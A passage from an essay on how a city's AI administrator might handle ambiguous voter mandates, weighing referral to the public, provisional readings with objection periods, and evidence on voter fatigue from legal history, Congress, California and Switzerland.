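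In practice the regress can be short, because a good answer removes more doubt than it leaves. Settling a doubt takes about 1.4 referrals on average if 30% of answers raise a new question serious enough to refer, and five if 80% do. At 98 days for each special election, five referrals would keep the traders waiting 490 days. Careful drafting of the first question can therefore save more time than it takes.

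But the regress does defeat the strict version of the argument, under which the AI may never choose between live readings. At some point someone has to act on words that aren't perfectly clear. The AI also has to judge which doubts are live, and it can't refer that judgement without first deciding it is worth referring. The public can limit this power by setting the test for a live doubt in advance, but the AI will still have to apply it.

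### Three things an answer can be

The weight of the argument from authority depends on what the public is doing when it answers. It may be reporting what voters meant, saying what it wants now, or making a new decision. The same ballot can be used for any of these, so the city has to say which one it is asking for.

A report of what voters meant is evidence about a decision the public already made, on the day of the original vote. Today's residents are only witnesses to that decision, and they may be poor ones, since some have forgotten what they meant and others moved in after the vote. The AI can reasonably judge the value of asking them by how accurate their answers are likely to be. Better evidence may exist elsewhere, such as a poll taken during the campaign.

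There may also be no common meaning to report. Gilbert cites Jane Schacter's 1995 study of 53 court cases about ballot initiatives, which found that judges nearly always said they were looking for the voters' intent. Many scholars call that search futile. In 1982, Californians approved a definition of insanity that required a defendant to be unable to understand the act "and" to tell right from wrong. The state's supreme court later read the "and" as "or", reasoning that the voters had meant to restore an older legal test that few of them can have known.

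Gilbert looks for the reading that the median voter preferred, since under reasonable assumptions a majority would have chosen it over any other. He counts everyone who voted, including opponents of the measure. In the riverbank example, 60,000 people supported the mandate and most of them meant B. If the 40,000 opponents already held the views they later expressed in the referral, 55,000 voters preferred A on the day of the original vote, and Gilbert's method selects A. Before the city could give $r$ a value, it would have to decide whether "what voters meant" covers only the mandate's supporters or everyone who voted.

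A statement of what people want now is useful for predicting complaints, and it may hint at what the original voters wanted if the electorate has changed little. But it doesn't amend the mandate. If a poll shows that residents have come to like ticketed events, the city can vote to change the rule. Until it does, an AI that follows the poll is replacing a binding decision with a non-binding one.

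What people want can also depend on how the city counts their preferences. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters that also fits the riverbank. Four voters rank tickets first, a compromise of free entry with tickets on Fridays second, and free entry third. Two rank the compromise first, then free entry, then tickets. One ranks free entry first, then the compromise, then tickets. If only first choices count, tickets win with four votes out of seven. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the compromise wins with nine points to eight for tickets. Until the city picks a counting rule, there is no single preference for $r$ to measure.

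**A fresh decision** settles what the mandate means from then on, so the answer can be unwise but can't be mistaken about the meaning. So $r$ equals 1 and the value of asking is $L(1-p)$, as it was for the delivery robots. That value is small when the AI can predict the vote, but the argument from authority is also strongest here. Nobody would let a pollster cancel an election and declare the winner, even if the pollster was 99% sure of the result.

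The formula doesn't include the value to the public of making the decision itself. On the earlier figures, adding a question to a scheduled ballot costs about 354,000 dollars, including voters' time and the delay. If $L$ is 3.5 million dollars and the AI is 99% sure of the outcome, the information is worth only 35,000 dollars. The referral is then justified if the city values making its own decision at about 319,000 dollars or more, which is just over five dollars for each of 60,000 voters. That amount may be reasonable for a question about who can use the river, but few residents would pay it to decide about a busker's hat.

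The difference between a report and a fresh decision also matters to people who have already acted. Suppose the traders ran a ticketed market last year and the city now chooses B. If the city's answer is a report of what the mandate always meant, last year's market broke the rules and the traders may owe refunds, but if it is a fresh decision, only future markets have to be free.

Legislatures have used this difference to their advantage. The French textbook *Institutions judiciaires* says that an interpretive law takes effect from the date of the law it explains, and calls this a more discreet but more insidious method than open retroactivity. In a Quebec pension dispute covered by the magazine Benefits Canada, the Supreme Court of Canada described a legislature that declares the meaning of its own law as doing the work of a court, with immediate effect on pending cases. The Louisiana Supreme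 Court was stricter in *Mallard Bay Drilling, Inc. v. Kennedy*, where the state legislature had passed an act to "clarify" its original intent after the court read a tax law differently. The court let the act apply only to the future. Hall (2007), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, argues that passing off new law as interpretation to make it retroactive violates constitutional principles. A city can avoid the problem by printing the effective date on the ballot and treating the answer as a new decision unless it has good evidence of what the original voters meant.

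### A country that referred its doubts

If the public's authority outweighed everything else, the AI would have to refer every real doubt about what a rule means back to the public. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes this kind of strict priority for shutdown commands, so that no benefit from other tasks could outweigh obeying one. Strict priority is workable for an order to stop, which is simple and rare, but doubts about the meaning of a rule come up all the time. France discovered this when it tried something close to a policy of always referring them.

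Before the Revolution, French appeal courts sometimes struck down royal laws, and liberal critics attacked judges as petty tyrants. Carpentier explains that the revolutionaries regarded statutes as the expression of the general will and wanted judges to be no more than its mouthpiece. A law of August 1790 barred the courts from taking any part in legislative power. It also required them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting, a procedure known as the *référé législatif*, or legislative referral.

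It had two forms. In the optional form, a judge who found a statute unclear could suspend the case and ask the legislature what it meant. The compulsory form applied when the Tribunal of Cassation, which could annul judgments but not decide cases itself, had annulled two judgments in the same dispute and a third court ruled the same way again. The tribunal then had to ask the legislature, which issued a decree declaring what the law meant.

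The optional form delayed lawsuits and gave judges an easy way to avoid hard cases. The system was meant to keep judges from making law, but it also drew the legislature into judging private disputes. A decree on the meaning of an inheritance law, issued while two brothers were fighting over a farm, in effect decided who got the farm. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, who helped draft the Napoleonic Code, argued that a legislator who intervenes in a live dispute is no less likely to be misled than a court.

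The Code of 1804 took the opposite approach. Under Article 4, a judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or inadequate can face prosecution for denial of justice. Article 5 forbids judges from laying down general rules when they decide a case. Together they require a judge to resolve the doubt, but only for the dispute at hand. Compulsory referral survived in modified forms until the 1837 law recorded in Criminocorpus' *Loi relative à l'autorité des arrêts rendus par la Cour de cassation*, which made the high court's view of the law binding after a second annulment.

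This history counts heavily against referring every doubt to a city. The French judges were writing to a legislature, whose members met regularly, could debate a question and could draft their own answer. An electorate can do none of this without months of preparation. The objection about private quarrels carries over too, because a referral about the night market invites 100,000 residents to judge a particular group of traders, whom some of them will know and dislike. (National courts of last resort in the European Union still have a duty to refer some doubts, but they refer them to another court.)

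The Code's solution doesn't fully carry over to an AI either. Article 5 limits the damage from a bad reading because other judges remain free to disagree. A single AI that handles every riverbank permit will probably read "open" the same way 500 times, and its reading will then work as a general rule, whatever its formal status. Article 4 obliges a judge to decide, but it doesn't justify deciding silently, since judges normally decide in public and give reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal.

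### Jefferson's proposal and Madison's objections

A more selective policy would send only the most serious doubts to the people. Thomas Jefferson proposed one in his draft constitution for Virginia. Any two of the three branches of government could call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it, if each branch agreed by a two-thirds majority.

In *Federalist, no. 49*, published in February 1788, Madison opposes regularly asking the people to settle disputes between the branches of government, but he first gives the case for asking them. The people granted the constitution, so they "can alone declare its true meaning", which is close to the argument from authority. He also concedes that a way to seek their decision should stay open "for certain great and extraordinary occasions".

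One of Madison's objections in Federalist No. 49 is that each appeal to the public implies some defect in the government, so frequent appeals would wear away the respect that makes it stable. Another is that they would stir up public passions, and he calls such experiments "of too ticklish a nature to be unnecessarily multiplied". His greatest objection is that the contest would be unfair. Legislators were numerous and well connected, so they would usually win over the public, and many would sit in the convention that judged their own conduct. The result would depend on parties and personalities instead of the merits.

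Madison was writing about power struggles between branches of government, and a dispute over a ticket booth is unlikely to weaken respect for the constitution. His point about unfair contests applies more directly. Café owners with a marketing budget have a better chance of winning a referral about the riverbank than people who walk there alone in the morning. If the AI also drafts the question and explains the options, it has an advantage that Madison's legislators lacked.

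The democratic reply is that citizens who are rarely consulted lose control over decisions and practice in making them. They lose control because a decision-maker that no longer needs their approval has less reason to keep track of what they want. Revel and Pénigaud warn that people may go further and defer to an AI because they believe its judgement is better, until nobody feels qualified to resist it and deference that began as a choice becomes unconditional.

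Asking residents becomes less valuable as they lose practice at deciding. Suppose that today $p$ is 0.80, $r$ is 0.95 and $L$ is 100, so a referral is worth 15 before costs. The AI seldom asks because votes are expensive. Ten years later it has improved to 0.90, while residents have stopped following riverbank affairs and their reliability has fallen to 0.85. The value of asking is now zero. The AI's calculation is correct, but partly because it seldom asked them, and nothing in the formula will prompt it to start asking again.

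A city could guard against this by putting a few large questions on ordinary ballots even when the AI is confident of the answer. This would be compatible with Madison's concession, but it assumes that voting on such questions keeps people informed. Switzerland's frequent referendums help to test that assumption.

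## Acting on a provisional reading and inviting correction

A city's AI has to act between votes. When an instruction is ambiguous, it can choose a reading, tell the public which one it chose, and keep the decision easy to undo.

### Ways to keep a decision open

A notice about the night market should quote the ambiguous word, explain both readings, say which one the AI is adopting and why, and tell residents how to object and by when. If the notice read only "Permit granted for a night market", residents would not know that the AI had chosen between two readings.

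With an *objection period*, the AI publishes its reading and waits before acting on it. For example, the traders might get their permit if fewer than 1,000 residents object within 30 days, and otherwise the question would go on the next scheduled ballot. Switzerland similarly puts an act of parliament to a popular vote if 50,000 citizens request one within 100 days. Objections should trigger a vote rather than decide the matter, since 1,000 objectors could be a small minority of the city.

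Acting on a provisional reading and inviting correction costs much less than referring every doubt. At 1,000 dollars a day, a 30-day wait costs traders and visitors 30,000 dollars. If one notice in twenty leads to a vote, at 354,000 dollars per vote, that adds an average of 17,700 dollars per notice, for a total of about 48,000 dollars.

In a *reversible trial*, the AI acts on its reading at once, but only for a fixed time. It could license the market for one summer, with stalls the traders can carry away, and let the permit lapse in October unless the city renews it. Residents would then vote on a market they had seen. The US Trade Act of 1974 similarly lets the president impose import surcharges of up to 15% to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, but they lapse after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

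Some actions, such as felling the willows, can't be done on a trial basis. A trial can also change the dispute over which reading is right. By October the traders will own stalls and have regular customers, and they will probably fight harder to keep the market than they fought to open it.

The AI can also choose its fallback reading, the one that applies if nobody answers, with an eye to who will respond. If it requires free entry, the traders lose money every week and have a strong reason to collect signatures for a vote. If it allows tickets, the loss is spread over thousands of walkers at a few dollars each, and perhaps none of them will bother. (Choosing the fallback also gives the AI power over the final result, which is a problem in its own right.)

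### Estimating a preference or provoking one

Judges face the same choice when a statute is still unclear after they have tried every method of interpreting it. Many legal scholars think judges must then rely on their own judgement. Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, borrows a different approach from contract law. If a contract gives no payment date, courts make payment due on delivery, because most buyers and sellers would want that. For statutes, he wants courts to satisfy "enactable preferences", meaning whatever the legislature would pass if it took up the question, not what opinion polls favour or legislators privately want.

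A *preference-estimating default* is the reading that the court expects to best satisfy legislative preferences. Elhauge would have courts look first at what the current legislature wants, if an agency decision or a later statute reveals it, and only then at what the enacting legislature wanted. He argues that legislators would accept losing influence over their own statutes after they leave in exchange for influence over every old statute that courts interpret during their term. Garrett, in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, a review of Elhauge's book, is doubtful. She points out that no legislature had told courts to put current preferences first, while about 80% of US state legislatures had directed them to consider the enactors' intent and the legislative history.

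Sometimes a less likely reading satisfies preferences better than the most likely one. In one of Elhauge's examples, a right-wing reading has a 40% chance of matching the legislature's preference, a left-wing reading 35% and a moderate one 25%. Suppose a reading causes 10 units of dissatisfaction if it is one step away from that preference and 20 if it is two steps away. The expected dissatisfaction is then 9.5 for the right-wing reading, 10.5 for the left-wing one and 7.5 for the moderate one. On the riverbank, free entry with tickets on Fridays could be the best provisional choice even if few voters had it in mind, because it would leave nobody very disappointed.

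A *preference-eliciting default* is a reading that a court picks because it will probably make the legislature settle the matter. Elhauge explains the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, as a default of this kind. If that reading is too lenient, prosecutors can ask the legislature to change it, whereas prisoners have little chance of getting a harsh reading changed. Another of his examples is *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Supreme Court interpreted statutes in favour of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, who had no political influence. Congress overrode the decision the same year.

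Elhauge would use an eliciting reading only under these conditions:

- Estimates of what the legislature wants are unclear.
- If the eliciting reading is wrong, the legislature is significantly more likely to correct it than to correct a mistake in the other direction.
- The harm done while everyone waits for a correction is acceptable.

*Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) shows how a court can keep a decision open. Congress had passed a law protecting endangered species regardless of cost, but kept funding a dam that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. The Supreme Court stopped the dam. Congress then created an exemption procedure and, when that did not save the dam, passed a second law that did. If the Court had let the dam destroy the habitat, a later vote could not have brought it back. Garrett doubts that the Court's choice of reading prompted Congress's response, because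 the majority and the dissent both openly called on Congress to act. If she is right, an AI may get an answer by asking plainly, without adopting a provocative reading.

### When the less likely reading is the better choice

Suppose a wrong reading of "open" does the city 10 units of harm a year for ten years. The AI gives reading A (tickets allowed) a probability of 0.8. If A is wrong, the harm continues for all ten years because each walker loses only a little and nobody organises a correction. The expected loss from adopting A is therefore 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

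Reading B (free entry) is wrong with probability 0.8. In that case the traders get it corrected after one year with probability $q$, which limits the loss to 10. Otherwise the loss is the full 100. The expected loss from adopting B is

$$0.8\,[10q + 100(1-q)] = 80 - 72q.$$

B is better only if $q$ exceeds about 0.83, so the AI needs to be at least 83% sure that someone will correct the mistake before it acts on a reading that has a one-in-five chance of being right.

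That figure depends heavily on how sure the AI is of A. If A has a probability of 0.55, B is better whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.20. If the probability is above 0.91, B is worse even when correction is certain. This is why Elhauge limits eliciting readings to cases where preferences are unclear, and he may not count a probability of 0.8 as unclear.

The walkers' ability to respond also matters. If they had a two-thirds chance of correcting a wrong A after one year, A's expected loss would fall to 8. B's expected loss would be 8 even if correction were certain, so B could at best tie with A.

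Delay also weakens the case for B. If a correction is certain but takes $T$ years, B's expected loss is $8T$, so B beats A only if the correction arrives within two and a half years.

A one-year trial of A followed by a scheduled vote doesn't depend on anyone objecting. If voters pick the right reading 90% of the time, the expected loss is 2 in the first year and 9 over the remaining nine. The total is 11 before counting the cost of the vote, well below A's 20. B would match that total only if $q$ were about 0.96.

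### How often Congress makes corrections

The case for an eliciting reading depends on $q$, and nobody has measured it well. Garrett notes that Elhauge's example supposes Congress might override 60 to 90% of readings that courts deliberately set against its preferences. She adds that no data support this range and that Elhauge does not claim any do.

Congress overrides a Supreme Court decision when it passes a law that changes the effect of the Court's reading of a statute. In 1991 the legal scholar William Eskridge found 121 overridden decisions from 1967 to 1990, far more than most of his colleagues expected. Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, argues that political polarisation has since shifted power from Congress to the Court, whether or not the justices sought it. He counted about 12 overrides per two-year Congress in 1975–1990 and 2.8 in 2001–2012, in figures published by SCOTUSblog.

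Eskridge returned to the question with Christiansen in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2014). They searched a legal database and committee reports and found 286 overrides of 275 decisions, with a peak in the 1990s and a steep fall after 1998.

| Decade of override | Overrides | Median years from decision to override |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 3.8 |
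| 1980s | 75 | 4.4 |
| 1990s | 104 | 4.7 |
| 2000s | 28 | 7.8 |

In *Response*, Hasen and James Buatti object that this total includes laws by which Congress changed a reading unintentionally, which can't count as replies to the Court. They went back to counting only deliberate overrides, added 25 from the new search, and still found a sharp decline, which continued through 2014. They blame polarisation. Christiansen and Eskridge give more weight to Congress's turn to terrorism, trade and tax cuts after 2001, and they expected overrides to recover.

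These counts don't determine $q$, because nobody knows how many of the decisions that Congress left alone it would have preferred to change. The delays are easier to apply. Half of all overrides took more than 4.6 years. When Congress mainly wanted to correct what it saw as a bad interpretation, the median delay was just under two and a half years and the average was four. With a four-year delay, B has an expected loss of 32 even if correction is certain, so judging by Congress's record, the AI should adopt A.

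A city could respond faster if its rules guaranteed a vote once enough people objected. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest something similar for Congress. If six justices certified a question and the relevant committees reported a bill, both chambers would consider it under fast-track rules, with no filibuster.

They also found that Congress was more likely to override a decision when a justice had invited it to. In 2007, for example, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in a pay discrimination case called on Congress to correct the majority's reading, and Congress did so in 2009. The invitations may not have caused the overrides, since justices may save them for cases where they expect a response. But the finding gives an AI some reason to tell the public plainly that its reading is open to correction.

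### Leaving large questions to the legislature

Under the *major questions doctrine*, American courts will not read unclear wording in a law as giving the executive a power of vast economic and political significance. Congress has to grant such a power clearly. The Supreme Court adopted the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-plant emissions. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), six justices held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports does not authorise tariffs. Only three of them relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought that ordinary methods of interpretation were enough.

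The doctrine works as a fallback reading, because the executive lacks the power until Congress grants it. A city could adopt the same rule for its AI, so that vague wording never authorises a thirty-year lease, however confident the AI is. The rule needs no estimate of $p$, which is an advantage if the AI tends to be overconfident. The city would still have to say what counts as large.

But the importance of a question is a poor guide to which side can get Congress to answer it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), an early case in this line, the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate cigarettes. Elhauge thinks the decision matched what Congress wanted at the time. Garrett suggests that the Court could have upheld the regulations to provoke a response. The tobacco industry was strong enough to block any new law it disliked, so a ruling against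 the agency gave the industry no reason to negotiate. A ruling against the industry would have led it to lobby Congress. The interim harm would have been modest, since the regulations restricted advertising, labelling and children's access but did not ban cigarettes. Congress did not give the agency authority over tobacco until 2009.

A fallback of "no" works best when the people who want a "yes" can get the question onto a ballot. A marina company that wants a lease can pay people to collect signatures, but families who want a large playground on the riverbank might wait for years.

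### What silence can tell the AI

The main objection to inviting correction is that silence may not be consent. Residents may not have seen the notice or realised that it affected them. Others may have understood it but had no organisation to help them collect 1,000 names. Christiansen and Eskridge found a similar pattern in Congress. Federal agencies took a noticeable part in 70% of overrides, and Congress adopted their view in three-quarters of those. Very few overrides advanced the interests of poor people or prisoners.

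Even a legislature's silence is hard to interpret. In the twelve years before *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), members of Congress introduced thirteen bills to overturn a tax ruling that denied exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools, and none became law. Two explanations fit these facts. Elhauge thinks Congress did not bother to write the ruling into law because it expected the Court to settle the matter. Garrett replies that the ruling's supporters may have feared defeat, since its opponents had already used spending bills to limit enforcement.

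The AI learns more from silence when a wrong reading would have been more likely to draw objections. Suppose it gives reading A an 80% probability of being right, and nobody would object if A were right. If there were a 90% chance of objections to A when it was wrong, silence would raise the probability of A to about 98%. If that chance were only 10%, silence would barely raise the probability, to about 82%.

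The city can make objections more likely by putting up signs at the riverbank, writing to nearby households and appointing an advocate for people who are unlikely to organise. It can also look for better evidence of acceptance than silence. Elhauge gives a legislature's inaction little weight unless it had been told of a reading and left it unchanged while amending or re-enacting a law in the same area. The AI could apply this test by printing its reading of "open" beside the next riverbank budget measure. If voters pass the budget and nobody proposes a change to the reading, that is better evidence than a month without objections on the city's website, though some voters will not have read the explanation.

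Christiansen and Eskridge propose that courts decide close cases in favour of groups with little influence in the legislature, so that the side better able to seek a correction has to do so. For the night market, that would favour B. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, rejects a general rule of reading unclear statutes against interest groups, because it takes a side in disputes that politics should settle. He would read a statute against the stronger group only when his conditions hold. Choosing B may also be unfair to the traders, who could lose a season to a reading that the AI considers probably wrong, simply because they are well organised. If the AI does choose B, its notice has to admit that it thinks A is more likely, or it will mislead the public about its view.

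An expiry date avoids some of these difficulties, because the question comes back whether or not anyone complains. Audits of silent decisions can also find mistakes that nobody reported.

Even so, a month without complaints does not mean the public has decided, and people who never saw the notice have not given the AI permission to choose. The city could grant that permission in advance by writing the procedure into the mandate, including the length of the objection period, the number of objections that forces a vote, and the actions the AI may never take provisionally.

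## What frequent votes do to voters

Objection periods and trials reduce the number of votes an AI needs, but the remaining votes still compete with every other election for people's time and attention. The danger is usually called voter fatigue, which covers five separate effects: voters may stay home, leave a question blank, know less about each question, vote for the status quo, or follow somebody else's recommendation.

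When some residents stay home or leave a question blank, the others decide it. Suppose 31,000 residents want free entry at the night market (reading B) and 29,000 would allow tickets (reading A). If 10% of B's supporters stay home but only 2% of A's do, A wins by 28,420 votes to 27,900, although nobody has changed their mind.

When voters know less about a question, the city's answer is less reliable, which lowers $r$. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large electorate, but votes for the status quo and votes that copy the same recommendation don't, because each kind pushes the result in one direction.

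The timing of the votes matters too. A resident might face thirty questions on one day, or one question on each of thirty Sundays. A long ballot can cause *choice fatigue*, the decline in attention or effort as a person faces more decisions. Frequent ballots may each be short, but the resident has to find time for them again and again, and may start to feel that missing one doesn't matter.

### Long ballots in California

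*Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) compares votes on the same question at different ballot positions in California, since comparing different questions at the top and bottom of a ballot would prove little. Every precinct votes on the same statewide propositions, but the number of local contests differs from place to place, so the same proposition might be a voter's twelfth decision in one precinct and the twentieth in the next.

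Voters who had already faced more decisions were significantly more likely to abstain on a contest or to take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8% and 6% of the propositions they studied would have passed instead of failing. The 8% is a share of abstentions, so if ten voters in a hundred skip a contest, fatigue accounts for fewer than one of them.

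*The effects of choice context on decision-making*, a study with the same design, found that moving a proposition ten places down the ballot added 1.3 percentage points to the "no" vote and 0.7 points to the blanks. Such small effects can change a close result. Suppose 60,000 people vote on a proposal that would win by 30,500 to 29,500 near the top of the ballot. If both figures are shares of all ballots, then ten places further down, "no" gains 780 votes and 420 more people leave the question blank, so the proposal loses by 30,280 to 29,300. A proposal with 60% support would have passed in either place.

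Researchers still disagree about how much of this is tiredness. A voter who leaves the bottom of the ballot blank may have come only for the contests at the top. Los Angeles County partly tested this from March 2020, when it reversed the usual order, putting city and local contests first and the presidential contest near the end. According to the county Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Alternate Ballot Order* (2024), participation rose by 11.6% in contests for mayor and by 16.8% in those for city council, but fell by only 2.5% in the presidential contest. Under both orders, each step down the ballot cut the share of voters who made a choice by about a fifth of a percent.

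The county introduced a new voting system at the same time, and the pandemic moved many voters to postal ballots, so the change of order may not explain all of this. But the gap between the mayoral and presidential contests is large. Voters will look for a contest they care about, even at the end of a long ballot, and skip the ones they have hardly heard of. They would probably skip a referral about what "open" means for a night market.

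### Shorter ballots in Switzerland

Swiss citizens cast binding votes on several days a year, on questions from the federal government and from their canton (one of the country's 26 states). *Overstrained Citizens?* (Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier, 2019, *European Journal of Political Economy*) looked for all five effects across more than 3,500 federal and cantonal propositions.

The study combined three datasets. Official results for 295 federal propositions from 1981 to 2015 gave the turnout, blank votes and "yes" votes in each canton. Telephone surveys of about 1,000 people after each polling day recorded how people said they had voted and whether they could recall what a proposition was about. A household panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, measured their interest in politics, sense of influence and satisfaction with democracy.

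The number of federal questions on a ballot is a poor test of voter fatigue, because the federal government sets that number and tends to put very important questions, such as joining the United Nations, to a vote on their own. People were about 8 points more likely to recall the content of a federal proposition when it was the only one than when there were four or more, but that may be because they cared more about it. Most of the gap is between ballots with one proposition and ballots with two, and the difference between two and four or more could be due to chance.

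Cantonal questions make a better test. Cantons often hold their votes on federal polling days, but the number of cantonal questions is almost unrelated to the number of federal ones. Legal deadlines also leave cantonal governments little room to choose a convenient date. So Stutzer and colleagues measured how people handled federal questions when their canton happened to add many of its own. The table compares five or more cantonal questions with none. Its last column compares cantons on the same federal question, which removes differences between questions.

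| Outcome for a federal question | Average | Change, main estimate | Change, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who could recall its content | 86% | −2.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Turnout | 45% | +1.9 points | +1.7 points |
| Blank votes | 2.6% | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| "Yes" votes | 48% | −0.4 points | +0.7 points |
| Votes in line with the government's advice | 61% | −1.6 points | +0.2 points |

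The changes in "yes" votes and in how often voters followed the government are small enough to be due to chance. Extra cantonal questions also didn't make voters consistently more likely to follow the largest party on the right or the left. An earlier study of Swiss votes found that people followed the government more when a ballot had several propositions, but Stutzer and colleagues suspect that the oldest votes in that study's long historical series produced the result.

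The loss of knowledge is modest. It was larger for a proposition's title than for its content, but the title matters less for casting a sensible vote. Voters were 6.6 points less likely to recall the title if their canton had added five or more questions. People over 50 lost less knowledge of the content than younger people. Ballots with four or more cantonal questions accounted for only about a tenth of the survey answers.

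Turnout rose, though fatigue should have lowered it. Stutzer and colleagues suggest that more questions give more people a reason to vote. The blank votes also fit this explanation. A single cantonal question raised turnout by about one percentage point and blank votes by 0.2 points, and further questions added few blanks. If voters were tiring, blanks should have kept rising with each question. Perhaps some people came for the cantonal question and left the federal one blank. For the riverbank, that might be harmless or even useful if the people who leave a referral blank don't mind how it turns out.

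### Why the two places may differ

The obvious difference between Californian and Swiss ballots is length. Californians in the study of ballot position faced over 30 items on average, according to a 2018 draft by Stutzer and colleagues. Swiss voters decide about three federal questions and one cantonal question on a polling day.

The Swiss results don't rule out an effect as strong as California's for each additional question. Swiss ballots may be too short to show it. If ten places on a Californian ballot add 1.3 points to the "no" vote, five places should add about 0.65. The 95% interval for the same-question estimate in Switzerland runs from a loss of 0.7 points in the "yes" vote to a gain of 2 points, so a loss of 0.65 is just inside it.

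Voting conditions also differ. The Swiss receive their federal and cantonal cards in one envelope, with booklets that summarise the arguments and give the government's advice. They fill in the cards at home, and more than 80% return them by post. Anyone who gets tired can finish another day. Voters don't have to fill in the cantonal cards first, so a federal question may get no less attention when the canton adds five of its own.

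The two studies also measured different things. Augenblick and Nicholson isolated the effect of having made more decisions before reaching a contest. The Swiss estimates also include the other effects of a crowded polling day, such as thinner news coverage of each question and parties spreading their campaign money over more questions. The combined effect was still small, which is reassuring, but Switzerland has had a long time to develop newspapers, parties and habits suited to frequent voting, and a city that starts holding referrals next year will not have these.

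A city with short ballots could probably add four referrals a year without leaving the range that Stutzer and colleagues studied in Switzerland, where voters decide about nine federal and six cantonal questions a year. If a city already has thirty items on its November ballot and prints the referrals after them, the evidence from California is more relevant. At the rate *The effects of choice context on decision-making* reports, moving a question down thirty places would add nearly 4 points to its "no" vote, if the effect grows steadily over that distance.

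### Whether too few votes also do harm

Stutzer and colleagues propose that decisions get better as the number of votes rises from a low level, but get worse beyond some point.

More frequent votes help voters at first, because people learn by voting. They find out where to get information and whose advice has served them well, which helps them with later questions. Newspapers and broadcasters cover the issues because their audiences have to decide on them, so information becomes easier for everyone to find. If votes become too frequent, people run out of time and interest, and each further question gets less thought. They may become easier to sway and, if they dislike the results, may lose faith in the process.

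If the hypothesis is right, a city has a reason to hold a few votes just to keep its residents in practice. To test the hypothesis, Stutzer and colleagues compared what people knew about a current federal proposition with how many propositions they had faced in the previous 12 months.

People were about 6 points more likely to recall the content after a year with 13 or more federal propositions than after a year with six to nine, and about 3 points less likely after a year with five or fewer. These figures fit the rising side of the curve, but they depend on how the years are grouped. With a different grouping, the gain after the busiest years shrank to 1.3 points and could have been chance. The number of cantonal propositions in the past year made almost no difference to knowledge. Recent votes of either kind didn't make people consistently more likely to leave a question blank or vote for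 the status quo.

People were slightly happier with democracy when they had faced more federal votes. The researchers used an index that counts the past year's propositions, giving more weight to recent ones, and adds those due within the next month. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher at the index's highest value than at its lowest, on a ten-point scale where the average was 6.06. People's sense of their own political influence was 0.18 points higher, against an average of 3.89. Because the panel follows the same people over time, lasting differences between contented and discontented people can't explain these increases.

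Something else that happened in the same years might explain the result for federal votes. Everyone in Switzerland faces the same federal votes, so a period with many of them could also have been one with a strong economy or a popular government. Cantonal votes differ from place to place, so they are better evidence, but they had no detectable link with satisfaction or influence. The panel therefore gives no sign that frequent votes make people less satisfied with democracy, and only weak support for the idea that they benefit people.

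Other research makes the educational benefit look doubtful. Stutzer and colleagues cite a comparison of American states which found that people in states with ballot initiatives knew no more about politics in general than people in other states. A few referrals a year may teach residents about the riverbank by giving them a reason to read about it, but nobody has shown that these votes would keep them in practice for other questions. Researchers also can't locate the top of the curve from Swiss data, because Switzerland rarely has years with almost no votes, and its busiest years don't seem to have had enough votes to lower quality.

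### More voting days

The Swiss turnout result concerns extra questions on a day when people were already voting. Adding voting days seems to have the opposite effect.

Political scientists often describe the decision to vote as a sum,

$$BP - C + D,$$

where $B$ is what a voter gains if their side wins, $P$ the chance that their vote decides the result, $C$ the cost of voting and $D$ the satisfaction of doing one's duty. In a large electorate $P$ is close to zero, so people vote mainly because $D$ outweighs $C$. A separate election for every referral makes them pay $C$ each time, and it may also weaken $D$.

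In *Election frequency, choice fatigue, and voter turnout*, Garmann (2017) compared municipalities in the German state of Hesse that faced the same contest but differed in how recently they had voted, because election dates were staggered. According to Stutzer and colleagues, a recent election lowered turnout in local elections but not in federal ones. Voters who have been to the polls recently apparently skip the contests they think matter less.

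Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues (2023), in *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout*, found that frequent votes of all types lower turnout in later parliamentary elections too. They used data on the significant elections and referendums in 22 European democracies from 1939 to 2019, along with two natural experiments and survey data. Party campaigns also became less effective at getting people to vote. Kostelka and colleagues conclude that citizens become less likely to vote as votes become more frequent. Some theorists of participation, including Carole Pateman, had expected the opposite, arguing that people who take part more often acquire the skills and the taste for it.

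A later experiment tested whether frequent elections weaken the sense that voting is a duty. In *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, Kostelka (2025) told 12,221 people in Czechia, France, Poland, Romania and Slovakia about Peter, a regular voter who was busy at work and missed a parliamentary election. Some participants read that it was the only election that year, while others read that Peter had already voted in one or three other elections that year. All participants then rated how acceptable it was that he didn't vote, from 0 to 10.

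When there had been no other election, the average rating was 4.48. One earlier election raised it by about 0.15, and three raised it by 0.4, or 9%. Whether the earlier election was presidential, municipal or European made no clear difference. People who saw voting as a duty were stricter with Peter overall, but earlier elections softened their judgement as much as anyone else's. The effect is small, and it concerns how people judge an imaginary man rather than whether they vote themselves. Kostelka expects the real effect to be larger, since people tend to excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others.

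The earlier comparison between the value of an answer to a city and the price of a vote left out the harm a vote can do to later elections. A special election about the night market in June might reduce turnout for the council election in November, even among residents who never think about the riverbank. The Californian and Swiss evidence on ballot length suggests that adding one question to a short November ballot would do much less harm. Nobody has estimated how a single local referral affects the next election, so the city can't reliably estimate this harm.

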